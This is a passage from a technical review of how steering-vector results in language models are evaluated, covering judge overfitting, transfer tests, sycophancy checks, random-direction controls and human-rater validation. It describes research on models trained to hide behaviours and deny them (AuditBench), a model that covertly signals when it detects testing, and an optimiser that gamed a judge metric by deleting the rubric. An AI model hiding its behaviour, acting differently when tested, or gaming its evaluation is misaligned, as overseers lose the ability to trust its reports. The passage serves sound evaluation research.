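Neuroscientists call this double dipping. Typically, a researcher searches a brain scan for the spots that respond most strongly to faces, then reports how strongly they respond in the same scan. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience*, checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them, or 42%, and could not rule one out in another 20. The count doesn't measure how far off each result was. The remedy, now standard advice, is to choose the spots with one part of the data and measure the response with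 another. This works because the main problem is that random noise affects which spots are chosen.

Two studies found little evidence of substantial overfitting to machine learning benchmarks, even though thousands of researchers had compared models on the same test images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and improvements on the old images came with even larger improvements on the new ones. If researchers had overfitted the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine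 Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) covered more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain this. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, sampling error on 10,000 test images is about 0.3 percentage points. If the errors of 1,000 equally good classifiers were independent, the best of them would score about one point above its true accuracy. In practice the gap is smaller, because similar classifiers fail on the same images. The small drop in Raj's steering scores on new questions fits this pattern.

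The correct labels in these benchmarks also don't depend on the classifier's output. An image classifier benefits from a mislabelled picture only if it happens to make the same mistake, and that won't help it on other pictures. An LLM judge, by contrast, scores whatever text the model writes, so the model can use a phrase the judge overrates in every reply. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample, and new data corrects only that case.

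### What carries over to steering

A steering sweep involves far fewer choices than these systems made. It usually makes one choice for all prompts, whereas a system that uses a metric to pick one of 20 translations makes a new choice for every sentence. Suppose the candidates are all equally good and the judge's errors on single replies are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the best-scoring of 20 replies to each prompt then overstates quality by about 0.56, on new prompts as well, because the judge selects there too. Choosing the best of 14 strengths by their average scores over 100 prompts overstates quality by only about 0.05, and this error disappears on new prompts if the strength isn't changed.

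A large gap like the one in *Mix and Match* is unlikely in a study that adds a single mean-difference vector and tunes one strength. But errors that recur at a given strength, such as a judge giving credit for looping replies, do not average out over prompts. A sweep can also move a model far from its normal behaviour with very little searching, since a researcher only has to raise α. Gao and colleagues warn that distance from the original model is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Steering is a good example, because it can produce damaged text without any search for replies that fool the judge.

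Other steering methods are closer to the systems in this section, including vectors trained directly on a reward. Letting a probe choose among replies steered at several strengths is best-of-n sampling. Rewriting the contrasting prompts also gives a search more freedom, because wording can affect parts of the evaluation that steering strength can't. Wahi describes a case in which an automatic optimiser, rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones, replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's answers, so it recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. That happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser kept the change.

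## Testing whether steered behaviour carries over to other tasks

Testing on new prompts of the same kind doesn't remove errors in the measure used for tuning. A transfer test keeps the steering setting fixed and gives the model a different task, where those errors are less likely to raise its score. For example, suppose the judge used for tuning overrates short answers that end in a smiley. That error would do little to help the emoji model if it had to write a page-long letter and a script checked where the emoji appeared.

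A good score on a different task is stronger evidence than a good score on new prompts. A poor score is harder to interpret because the original result may have been inflated, or the vector may work on only one kind of task. How informative a poor score is depends on what changed between the two tasks.

### From multiple choice to free text

Many steering studies measure how likely a model is to pick one of two given answers, but users will read whole replies. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that researchers should test steering in the setting where they mean to use it. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward accepting correction and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model agreed when the prompt listed "yes" and "no" as options. When the prompt left out the options, it replied that it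 could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

A result from one prompt is weak evidence. Pres and colleagues also ran a wider test on sets of 50 open-ended prompts, but they did not score text that the steered model wrote freely. They measured how likely the model was to produce continuations that GPT-4 had written in advance. Steering toward accepting correction made continuations that opposed this behaviour slightly less likely, but did not make those that matched it more likely. Steering toward short-term rewards made both kinds less likely, so a researcher who tracked only the opposing continuations would have counted it as a success. Pres and colleagues concluded that some interventions were less effective than earlier reports had suggested.

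Raj used the settings from the multiple-choice tuning with a 3-point capability limit and had four models write replies to 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each reply from 0 to 4 without knowing which model had written it or how Raj had steered that model.

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
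| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as the multiple-choice results predicted, but the prompts covered language-technology research and politics, the same two subjects as the questions used to make the vector. Steering could lower refusal but not raise it. Hallucination increased when Raj steered in either direction. Perhaps adding any vector of this length makes answers less accurate, and this outweighs the effect of the vector's direction. Raj could have tested this with random vectors of the same length, but used them only on the multiple-choice questions.

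The averages leave out some of the worst replies. In 12 of the 288 matched sets of three replies, at least one reply was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and Raj removed the whole set before judging. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, which failed to finish 7 of 24 replies when steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. Removing whole sets keeps the remaining comparisons fair, but a user would count an unfinished reply as a failure, and a multiple-choice score can't reveal one.

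Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings. The judge was not given the steering direction, so its errors are unlikely to explain the steady rise in sycophancy. A change in tone that accompanied steering could still have affected its scores. The differences for refusal and hallucination are only a few tenths of a point, so modest errors could matter more there.

### From one subject to another

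Raj also tested whether sycophancy steering carries over between subjects, again using multiple-choice questions. One vector came from the questions about language-technology research and another from the political questions, and Raj tried each on both subjects. The layer and strength had already been chosen on the pooled questions, so both subjects had influenced them.

Steering shifted answers the right way on the other subject in 14 of 16 combinations of model, source and steering direction, and in nine of those the shift was large enough to rule out zero effect. A partly different set of nine combinations had a clear effect on their own subject. Among these, the median effect on the other subject was 46.5% as large as the effect on their own.

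It would be natural to conclude that about half the effect survives a change of subject. But by the published gains, the nine ratios run from about −70% to more than 250%, and in three cases the effect was larger on the other subject. Some questions are simply easier to shift than others, as the gains for Llama 3.1 show when Raj steered it away from sycophancy:

| Source of the vector | Gain on language research | Gain on politics |
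|---|---|---|
| Language research | 0.264 | 0.070 |
| Politics | 0.085 | 0.032 |

The language-research vector has a larger effect than the politics vector on both subjects. When the subject changes, its effect falls to about 27% of its original size, while the politics vector's effect rises to about 266%. The politics vector looks better at transferring only because the political questions are harder to shift. A fairer measure would compare a vector from another subject with the target subject's own vector on the same questions.

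The hallucination vectors did poorly in free text but carried over well to another multiple-choice dataset. Raj applied the frozen settings to 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In seven of the eight combinations of model and direction, steering shifted answers as intended, by 0.035 to 0.092. For this behaviour, changing the questions mattered less than changing the format. Transfer between two multiple-choice datasets is therefore weak evidence that a vector will work in conversation.

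### Mirrored cases

A vector that makes a model contradict its users will score well on any sycophancy test in which the user is always wrong. Changing the test's subject or format would not expose this flaw, so the test must include cases in which the user is right.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran such a test in *SteerCheck*. To set the steering strength, they used KL divergence to measure how much each vector disturbed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts, then adjusted the strength until the disturbance fell within a narrow range. They did not use behaviour scores to set the strength, so they could not have inflated the results by choosing one that had scored well by luck or been overrated.

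Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user asserts a wrong answer and one in which the user asserts the right one. They measured how strongly two models preferred the correct answer, first by scoring complete answer choices and then by scoring correct and incorrect continuations. The vector was meant to reduce sycophancy, and when the user was wrong it raised the score for both models under both scoring methods. They point out that a paper on such a vector would most naturally report this score.

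| Model and measure | Score when the user is wrong | Change in score when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, answer choices | Rose | +3.06 |
| Qwen3-14B, continuations | Rose | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, answer choices | Rose | −0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, continuations | Rose | −0.13 |

Luo and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.10 when the user was right, and only the first combination stayed within that limit. In the other three, the vector seems to have made the model oppose the user whether or not the user was right.

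Even the successful combination produced no net gain in correct answers. When the user was wrong, Qwen's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.1% (51 correct answers to 50). When the user was right, it stayed at 63 out of 64. A preference score can rise a lot on questions the model already answers correctly, so the average can rise even if the model corrects no wrong answers.

Luo and colleagues found a similar result in a larger test, using three models and 1,024 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The preference for the correct answer increased reliably in Qwen but not in DeepSeek, and it fell in Gemma-3-27B. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of them. They added Gemma after seeing partial results for the other two models, so it isn't a fully independent repetition. But because the Gemma result went against the vector, there is little reason to suspect that they selected the model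 to favour it.

### What random directions can rule out

Luo and colleagues also steered Qwen3-14B in 320 random directions, because comparing a steered model with an unsteered one cannot show how much of the change depends on the vector's direction. They set the strength of each direction to disturb neutral text by the same amount. On their original sycophancy questions, the real vector raised the score by 4.23. The random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much, and none raised it as much as the real vector did.

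Random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, so a gain of one point on this test would have been weak evidence that a vector had anything to do with sycophancy. These directions are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so effects that reverse with direction cancel in their average. The 1.12 that remains must come from disturbing the model in any direction. For the real vector, the same quantity is the average of its effect and the effect of its exact opposite. The real vector raised the score by 4.23 and its opposite lowered it by 3.90, so this average is only about 0.17. Subtracting 1.12 from 4.23 to correct for the disturbance would therefore probably remove too much.

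This also helps explain why Raj's random vectors had an average gain of almost zero. Raj steered both toward and away from each behaviour and counted a change as a gain only if it went the intended way. A generic shift toward sycophancy would count as a gain in one direction and a loss in the other, and the two would mostly cancel out. Luo and colleagues reported the average for only one direction, so such a shift stays visible in their results.

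But beating random directions is a weak test. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the real vector. Luo and colleagues also tested directions from two other sources. Those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector, an angle of more than 70 degrees, achieved 73% of its effect. A vector can therefore beat every random direction while pointing only roughly toward the intended concept. They made this comparison after they had the main results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

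One of those other sources was the control in which researchers shuffle the labels of the contrasting pairs, as Raj did. Shuffling shortens the average difference between the pairs, but researchers then scale it back up, and the result can still point largely along the original vector. A quarter of Luo and colleagues' shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Only four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8. Adding pairs does not help, because the real and accidental parts of a shuffled average shrink at the same rate. This overlap, rather than a real vector no better than noise, may explain why some of Raj's shuffled vectors matched the real one at more than a quarter of settings.

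### Tasks the model already does well

In the mirrored cases, the steered answer is sometimes wrong. Such cases are also useful for reasoning tasks, where a vector may only make the model favour one label. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to say whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered that it follows. This was correct when the statements were "Alice is Bob's friend" and "Bob is Alice's friend", but wrong when they were "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to herself".

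Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the difference between successes and failures. When they applied it only to the rules the model got wrong, accuracy reached 100%. The other rules were unaffected because the vector was switched off for them. When they then applied it to 500 items from rules the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The steered model wrongly classified 298 of these items as containing contradictions.

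To test whether the vector did more than favour a label, the researchers replaced it with a constant added to the raw score of the word "contradiction". The constant also gave 100% accuracy on the failing rules when applied only to those rules. On three other reasoning benchmarks, with 100 items each, the constant and the vector produced identical accuracies. Steering only the final label corrected all the errors, while steering the model only as it wrote its reasoning corrected none. These results make it unlikely that the vector repaired the model's reasoning.

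The choice of strength complicates the main result. According to the paper's text, no strength fixed the failing rules without damaging the mastered ones. But the published sweep lists 100% accuracy on the source benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength used in the tests. If the sweep is right, the 40.4% result may come from applying the vector too strongly, and a weaker setting might have passed. The comparison with a constant bias supports the label explanation more directly than the fall in accuracy does.

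An ordinary check for side effects would probably miss this problem. Trivia questions, for example, don't offer "contradiction" as an answer, so a bias toward that word wouldn't lower the score. Yuan and Vlachos recommend testing on rules that use the same labels and that the model handles correctly at least 95% of the time. They also suggest plotting how often the model gives each label before and after steering, which needs no new data.

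In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests, then checked whether the models still refused harmful ones. The models mostly still refused ordinary harmful requests. But when the harmful requests were disguised, all four were less safe than their unsteered versions, even with steering methods designed to preserve appropriate refusals.

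Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength that best combined compliance with harmless requests and refusal of ordinary harmful ones. Of the two safety checks, the one on ordinary harmful requests therefore measures behaviour they had selected for, while disguised requests played no part in the choice. They also found that the activations for disguised requests lay close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests would affect both.

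### Tests with a known answer

Some experimenters train a model to have a particular property so that they know the right answer before they test a tool on it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or inventing citations, and not to admit it. A language model acting as investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. The score was the share of investigations in which an LLM classifier, which was given the answer, judged at least one guess correct.

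Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their steering vectors on a different task from the one in their final test. They tried nine strengths on 12 of the models and asked another classifier, which was also told the hidden behaviour, whether each steered reply contained evidence of it. They balanced the amount of evidence against coherence and chose a strength of 0.75 for a vector meant to increase honesty. In the final test, investigators who could see honesty-steered replies succeeded in 22.3% of investigations, compared with 35.5% for those who had only ordinary chat.

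Honesty-steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. These false confessions don't have to affect the tuning classifier's score if it is given the true behaviour, but an investigator has to spend time following them up. The tool therefore made investigations less successful, even though the evidence the classifier found in the replies may have been real.

The final results include the 12 models used for tuning, and six of the 14 behaviours had also appeared in tuning. Any bias from this overlap should have favoured steering, so it can't explain why the honesty vector did badly. A second vector came from contrasting replies that were forced to open with a confession against replies that opened normally. It went through the same tuning and beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues had to run the investigations to learn which vector would help.

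Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, made success much easier to score by using a symbol that a script can detect without error. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then steered the trained model with a vector taken from the model before this training, using prompts about evaluation and ordinary use.

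Donnelly and colleagues chose layers and strengths using StrategyQA, a question-answering dataset, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They reported results on 14 sets of prompts, of which only WildChat had played a part in that choice. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol for five of them:

| Prompts | No steering | Steered toward "evaluation" | Steered toward "ordinary use" | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
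|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| IFEval (verifiable instructions) | 2.8 | 17.2 | 1.3 | 51.4 | 0.0 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 63.2 | 62.6 | 37.9 | 83.3 | 0.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

Steering toward ordinary use lowered the rate on all 14 sets, and steering toward evaluation raised it on 13, though on two of those the rate was already above 99%. The effect was at least as large on HarmBench as on WildChat, so the effect did not depend on the material used for tuning. This is among the best evidence of transfer for any steering vector discussed here, because the prompts were new and the scoring did not rely on a judge's opinion.

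The last two columns show that steering left the symbol in nine out of ten MMLU answers, while one sentence in the system prompt almost eliminated it. The behaviour could clearly be changed on those questions, but the vector changed it only a little.

Donnelly and colleagues also used the same vector as a detector, applying it to the model's activations just before it began to reason to predict whether the symbol would appear. Across four sets of prompts, the median area under the curve was 0.485, about what guessing would give. The vector could therefore shift the behaviour even though it did not predict which prompts would produce it. Successful transfer showed that the edit worked, but not that the vector matched whatever the model uses to recognise a test.

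### Losses on abilities outside the tuning set

Researchers can also test whether abilities that should stay the same do so on other tasks. Raj limited the accuracy loss on three benchmarks that a model can answer without writing anything out. Under the settings with a 3-point limit, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that call for written working. The models also predicted Wikipedia text less well, with perplexity up by 6.63%.

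The mathematics figure is imprecise. Raj used the same 64 problems in every condition, so one problem is worth 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 conditions had a loss large enough to rule out zero. Because the conditions share the same problems, averaging over them doesn't remove the sampling error. Still, losses tended to grow with steering strength, a pattern that chance alone would not produce. The rank correlation was 0.57 for mathematics and 0.82 for text prediction, which Raj measured on more than 32,000 tokens per model.

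Written working may suffer more because an error in an early step spoils the later ones, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one correct choice. But Goyal and Daumé also tested on GSM8K, using 500 problems, and four of their five methods caused no significant loss on any model. They steered a different behaviour and chose strengths by a different rule, so the loss probably depends on both the behaviour and the rule.

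*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, the comparison in which steering failed to beat prompting, evaluated 23 methods on 15 metrics. Using that many metrics makes it less likely that a method will look harmless only because researchers happened to preserve performance on the few benchmarks they checked. It also makes it more likely that at least one metric will fall by chance. Researchers who use many metrics should therefore state in advance which losses would count against the method, or confirm any surprising loss on new questions.

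### A narrow behaviour or an inflated result

A failed transfer test does not necessarily discredit the original score, because the vector may have a real effect on only some tasks.

The earlier formula shows why the transfer score alone can't settle this. If the true effects of the candidate settings correlate at q between the old task and the new one, and the new instrument's errors are unrelated to the old one's, the chosen setting's expected lead on the new task is

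mqτ²/S

In the example with 500 prompts per strength, the chosen strength had a measured lead of 0.24, of which half was real. If half of that real lead transfers (q = 0.5), the lead on the new task will be 0.06. If the judge made larger errors, so that only a quarter of the measured lead was real, but all of that quarter transfers, the lead on the new task will also be 0.06. A vector with a real but narrow effect can therefore give the same result as a vector whose score was mostly judge error.

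The most direct way to tell a narrow effect from an inflated score is to retest the frozen setting on the original task, using new prompts and an independent measure. If the effect holds up there but disappears on other tasks, it is narrow. If it shrinks there too, the first score was inflated. Raj's free-text test lacks this comparison, so the weak result for refusal could have either explanation.

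It also helps to know whether anything could have worked on the new task. Donnelly and colleagues' model rarely produced its symbol in tasks that involved using tools. Even when the model was told outright that the task was an evaluation, the rate was 6.3% on one such set and 0.4% on another, so a steering vector's failure there would reveal very little about the vector. Luo and colleagues made a similar check on their specificity tests. After the sycophancy vector did not pass all of them, they ran much the same tests on a vector that makes models continue in French. It passed in both models, which shows that tests of this kind can be passed.

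Two further experiments can show why a steering vector has little effect on a new task. If a vector built from the new task's own examples also has little effect, the task is hard to steer, as the political questions were for Llama 3.1. If the old vector works once researchers choose a new strength on separate examples, only the strength was specific to the first task. Either way, researchers need another set of prompts for the adjusted intervention's final score.

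The objection doesn't apply when steering does too much instead of too little. A vector that makes a model contradict users who are right, or report contradictions where there are none, affects much more than it was meant to. Its original score may be an accurate count of disagreements or "contradiction" labels but still be wrong as a measure of honesty or reasoning.

A narrow effect is a more serious problem when researchers have claimed a broad one. If they report only that steering reduced sycophancy in multiple-choice questions about politics, their finding still holds even if the vector fails in free text. Reporting that the model became less sycophantic implies that the effect carries over to other tasks, and results from the tuning task alone can't support that claim.

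## Checking steering results with human raters

A transfer test changes the task, but a model or a script usually still scores the replies. Researchers can also ask people to rate them. Most steering studies that do this have people label a sample of replies that the judge has already scored, then report how well the labels agree with the judge's scores. A few collect human ratings of both steered and unsteered replies, which gives a second estimate of steering's effect. Agreement alone is weak evidence that the judge's estimate isn't inflated, because a judge can agree with people on most replies and still exaggerate the difference that steering makes.

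### How well judges agree with people

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (*When is Your LLM Steerable?*, 2026) steered three small models toward 150 concepts, from using emojis to taking on the persona of a caring peer. GPT-5-nano labelled each of 1.42 million replies as under-steered, successful or over-steered, and three annotators then labelled a random sample of 600. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, 2026) steered a model to write like a user instead of an assistant, and asked 30 people to rate 200 of its messages. The table compares these checks with those for AxBench and for the sycophancy vector that Luo and colleagues tested.

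| Study | Judge | People and replies | Judge's agreement with people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | GPT-4o-mini | 5 people, 30 replies each | Correlation 0.58 | Correlation 0.57 |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | 3 people, 600 replies | Cohen's kappa 0.83 | – |
| Jeong and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | 30 people, 200 messages, 6 ratings each | Rank correlation 0.80 | Kendall's W 0.70 |
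| Luo and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 3 people, 1,368 replies | Macro-F1 0.562 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.985 to 1 |

The studies use different statistics on different material, so these figures don't rank the judges.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* cites the AxBench figures in support of its own judge. The judge agreed with a person about as well as another person would. But the quirks of five people partly cancel when their ratings are averaged, whereas a single judge applies the same quirks to every reply. If a very large panel had rated the replies, the judge's correlation with the panel's average would have been about 0.77 (0.58 divided by the square root of 0.57), leaving about 40% of the variation in the average unexplained.

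The sample is also small, and with 30 replies, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The replies came from six methods at one layer of one model, so an even split would give each person five replies per method, far too few to show whether the judge favours one method over another. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* relies on this check for 23 methods and two models.

Fan and colleagues' kappa of 0.83 looks stronger, but the judge may still miscount successes. Averaged over their models and methods, about 18% of steered replies succeeded, or about 110 in a sample of 600. If half the failures came from too little steering and half from too much, a kappa of 0.83 would mean about 64 disagreements. Most borderline cases involve success because it is the middle category. The sample also can't show whether the judge becomes more lenient as steering gets stronger, because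 for mean-difference vectors it has only 100 replies per model across 45 strengths, or about two per strength.

GPT-5-nano's labels matched the annotators' labels better than they matched those of GPT-5.5, a much stronger model (kappa of 0.74). Comparing one model judge with another is therefore an imperfect substitute for comparing it with human raters.

### Why high agreement does not rule out inflation

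Suppose 20% of an unsteered model's replies show the target behaviour, and steering raises this to 40%. The judge recognises the behaviour slightly more often in steered replies, but it also produces more false positives on them.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that show the behaviour | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those that the judge catches | 90% | 95% |
| Share of other replies that the judge wrongly counts | 5% | 20% |
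| Success rate the judge reports | 22% | 50% |
| Replies on which the judge is right | 94% | 86% |

The judge measures an effect of 28 points, but the real effect is 20. In a sample with equal numbers of steered and unsteered replies, its ratings would match those of accurate human raters 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Many papers would present those figures as a successful validation.

The inflation comes from the change in error rates. If p is the true rate, s the share of real cases the judge catches, and f the share of other replies it wrongly counts, the judge reports

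sp + f(1 − p)

If s and f are the same for steered and unsteered replies, the reported effect is the true effect multiplied by (s − f). With the unsteered error rates, that would be 0.85 × 20 = 17 points, so a judge with constant error rates understates the effect. The other 11 points come from changes in the error rates. The judge catches more real cases, which adds 2 points, and gives more false positives, which adds 9.

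Steering can easily cause extra false positives, because it may add surface signs of a behaviour without producing the behaviour itself. For example, a vector meant to make a model warmer might add exclamation marks to a cold reply. An unsteered model rarely writes such replies, so a validation sample of ordinary text would contain few of these false positives.

A more useful check compares the judge's average with the human average separately for steered and unsteered replies. In this example, the judge's average is 2 points too high without steering and 10 points too high with it, so the judge inflates the measured effect of steering by 8 points. Low agreement doesn't prove inflation either, because a judge that makes many mistakes in both directions can still get both averages right.

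### The role vector: human ratings at every strength

Jeong and colleagues' data allow this comparison because people rated the same number of messages at each steering strength. The study is about simulated users, language models that play a customer or a student so that developers can test a chatbot without recruiting people. These simulators tend to write like assistants, in long, polite and complete messages.

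To build a vector for the user's role, the researchers had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on real conversations from the user's perspective and from the assistant's, then averaged the difference between the activations. GPT-5 Mini filtered out reflections that didn't fit the role, so its choices affected the vector. It also rated each steered message from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and information pacing, which is high when a message leaves details for later.

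For the human check, the model wrote requests for 50 task goals at four steering strengths. A strength of 0.3 means the added vector is 30% as long as the hidden state. Each of the 30 participants rated 40 requests on the judge's three scales. Six people rated each request, for a total of 1,200 sets of ratings. The participants' instructions did not mention steering.

| Steering strength | Average human score | Average judge score | Judge minus people |
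|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.23 | 1.63 | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.62 | 1.89 | −0.73 |
| 0.2 | 3.29 | 2.76 | −0.53 |
| 0.3 | 3.77 | 3.39 | −0.38 |

Human raters confirmed that steering had a large effect. Their average rating rose by 1.54 points between no steering and the strongest setting, while the judge's rose by 1.76. The judge gave lower scores than people at every strength, but the gap was smaller at the strongest setting than without steering. The judge therefore overstated the gain by 0.22 points, or 14%, even though its scores for individual messages correlated with the human averages at 0.80.

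The separate scales show larger errors, which partly cancel in the overall score:

| Scale | Human gain | Judge's gain | Correlation between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 1.86 | 2.38 | 0.798 |
| Informality | 1.14 | 0.48 | 0.439 |
| Information pacing | 1.60 | 2.42 | 0.754 |

The judge overstated the gain by 28% for brevity and 51% for pacing, and understated it by 58% for informality. A good correlation with human ratings doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the gain's size. For pacing, the correlation was 0.754, so the judge ranked messages much as people did, but a paper that reported only the judge's scores would have exaggerated the effect by half.

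People agreed less about informality, which is a vaguer trait than brevity. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.432 for informality and 0.800 for brevity, equivalent to average rank correlations between two raters of about 0.32 and 0.76. But disagreement among people explains only part of the judge's poor result. Averaging six ratings removes much of the individual variation, so by the usual reliability formula an ideal judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the average human rating. GPT-5 Mini rarely gave a high score for informality. Its average was 1.02 without steering and 1.50 at the strongest setting.

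The likelier explanation for this inflation is that steering changed the kind of text the judge had to score. Choosing the setting with the highest judge score probably did not cause it, because the researchers did not choose that setting. They used the judge in a sweep over layers and strengths, but at a strength of 0.3, two other layers scored higher than the one they used. A strength of 0.4 scored higher still, but they rejected it because the messages became extremely short and mostly repeated the task goal. Results can therefore be inflated even when researchers don't choose the top-scoring setting.

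### SteerCheck: when human raters change the verdict

Luo and colleagues also had Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite write free-text replies for the 64 facts in their mirrored sycophancy test. Three people rated the replies without knowing which intervention had produced each one. The 1,368 replies came from the unsteered models and from the same models steered with the vector, its exact opposite, or random and other control directions.

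Before the test, the researchers required that the share of replies stating the correct fact rise when the user was wrong and fall by no more than 10 percentage points when the user was right. Both requirements had to hold at the lower end of a one-sided 99% confidence interval.

| Model | Change when the user is wrong (lower bound) | Change when the user is right (lower bound) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
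| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 points (−9.4) | 0 (0) | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 points (+4.7) | +3.1 points (−6.3) | Pass |

DeepSeek passed and Qwen failed under the human ratings, reversing the result from the earlier preference scores, where only Qwen had passed, and by only one of two scoring methods. In free text, DeepSeek corrected the user on a net 11 more facts out of 64, and Qwen on one more. The preference scores may still have been right, because the format changed from scoring prepared answers to writing new ones, but neither test could have replaced the other. Qwen may also have improved modestly despite failing, since its lower bound lies 11 points, or about seven facts, below the estimate.

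An LLM judge, Gemma-3-27B, also labelled the replies, but its macro-F1 was 0.562, below the 0.80 that the researchers had required in advance. For each category, F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. In at least one main category, the judge's F1 was zero because it identified no cases correctly.

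Raw agreement could have hidden this failure. The raters found that 1,141 of the 1,368 replies stated the correct fact, 146 stated a false one, 34 were mixed and 47 were unresolved. A judge that labelled every reply "correct" would agree with them 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 across these four categories would be only 0.23. However, misjudging a few dozen replies in the rare categories can lower macro-F1 even if those replies hardly affect the size of the steering effect.

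The judge and the human raters also disagreed about whether steering helped DeepSeek. The judge labeled 118 of 128 replies good without steering and 110 with it, while the raters counted 13 more replies with the correct fact under steering. The measures differ, since a good reply also had to respond suitably to the user's position and meet several standards of quality. But the raters found every reply relevant and all but one coherent, so a loss of relevance or coherence can't explain the drop. Researchers who relied on this judge might have discarded a vector that worked.

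The three raters gave the same verdict on the facts for all 1,368 replies, and they split on only 15 about whether the model had sided with the user. The task was easy because most replies were plainly correct, but unanimity on that many replies is still unusual, particularly when some are mixed. Nearly all the replies were cut off at 64 tokens, so the ratings apply to the openings of answers, and a longer reply might have contradicted itself later.

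### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Human ratings of a sample can correct a judge's score for the full set of replies. For each condition, researchers calculate

corrected average = judge's average over all replies + average of (human score − judge's score) over a random sample

The corrected effect is the steered average minus the unsteered one. Survey statisticians call this method a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference. It works even if the judge is biased, because the sample estimates the bias and the formula removes it.

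In the earlier example, people would on average score the steered sample 10 points lower than the judge does and the unsteered sample 2 points lower. The corrected rates are 50 − 10 = 40% and 22 − 2 = 20%, which gives the true effect of 20 points. Calculating one correction from a pooled sample would not work, because it would subtract the same amount from both rates (6 points with equal numbers from each condition) and leave the effect at 28 points.

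The judge's scores can still make the result more precise. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 replies per condition and people score 100 of them. The corrected effect has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, compared with about 12 for the 100 human ratings alone. The gain depends on how closely the judge's scores track the human scores within each condition. If the differences between human and judge scores vary more than the human scores do, the correction makes the estimate noisier, and researchers would do better to use the human ratings alone.

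The judge overstates the effect by 8 points here, and a study would need about 230 human ratings per condition for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant bias. A check with 50 ratings per condition would usually miss it, so finding no significant difference between the judge and people in a small sample is weak evidence that the judge is unbiased.

The correction also requires the rated replies to be a random sample of those behind the reported score. In Jeong and colleagues' main experiment, with 100 task goals, the judge's average rose from 1.51 to 3.76, a gain of 2.25. On the 50 goals in the human check, at the same layer and strength, the gain was 1.76. The largest difference was in informality, where the judge gave steered messages an average of 3.66 in the main experiment and 1.50 in the human check. Subtracting the 0.22 points of inflation from the main experiment's gain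 would give 2.03, but the judge's scores differed so much between the two sets of messages that its error may have differed too.

### Where human ratings fall short

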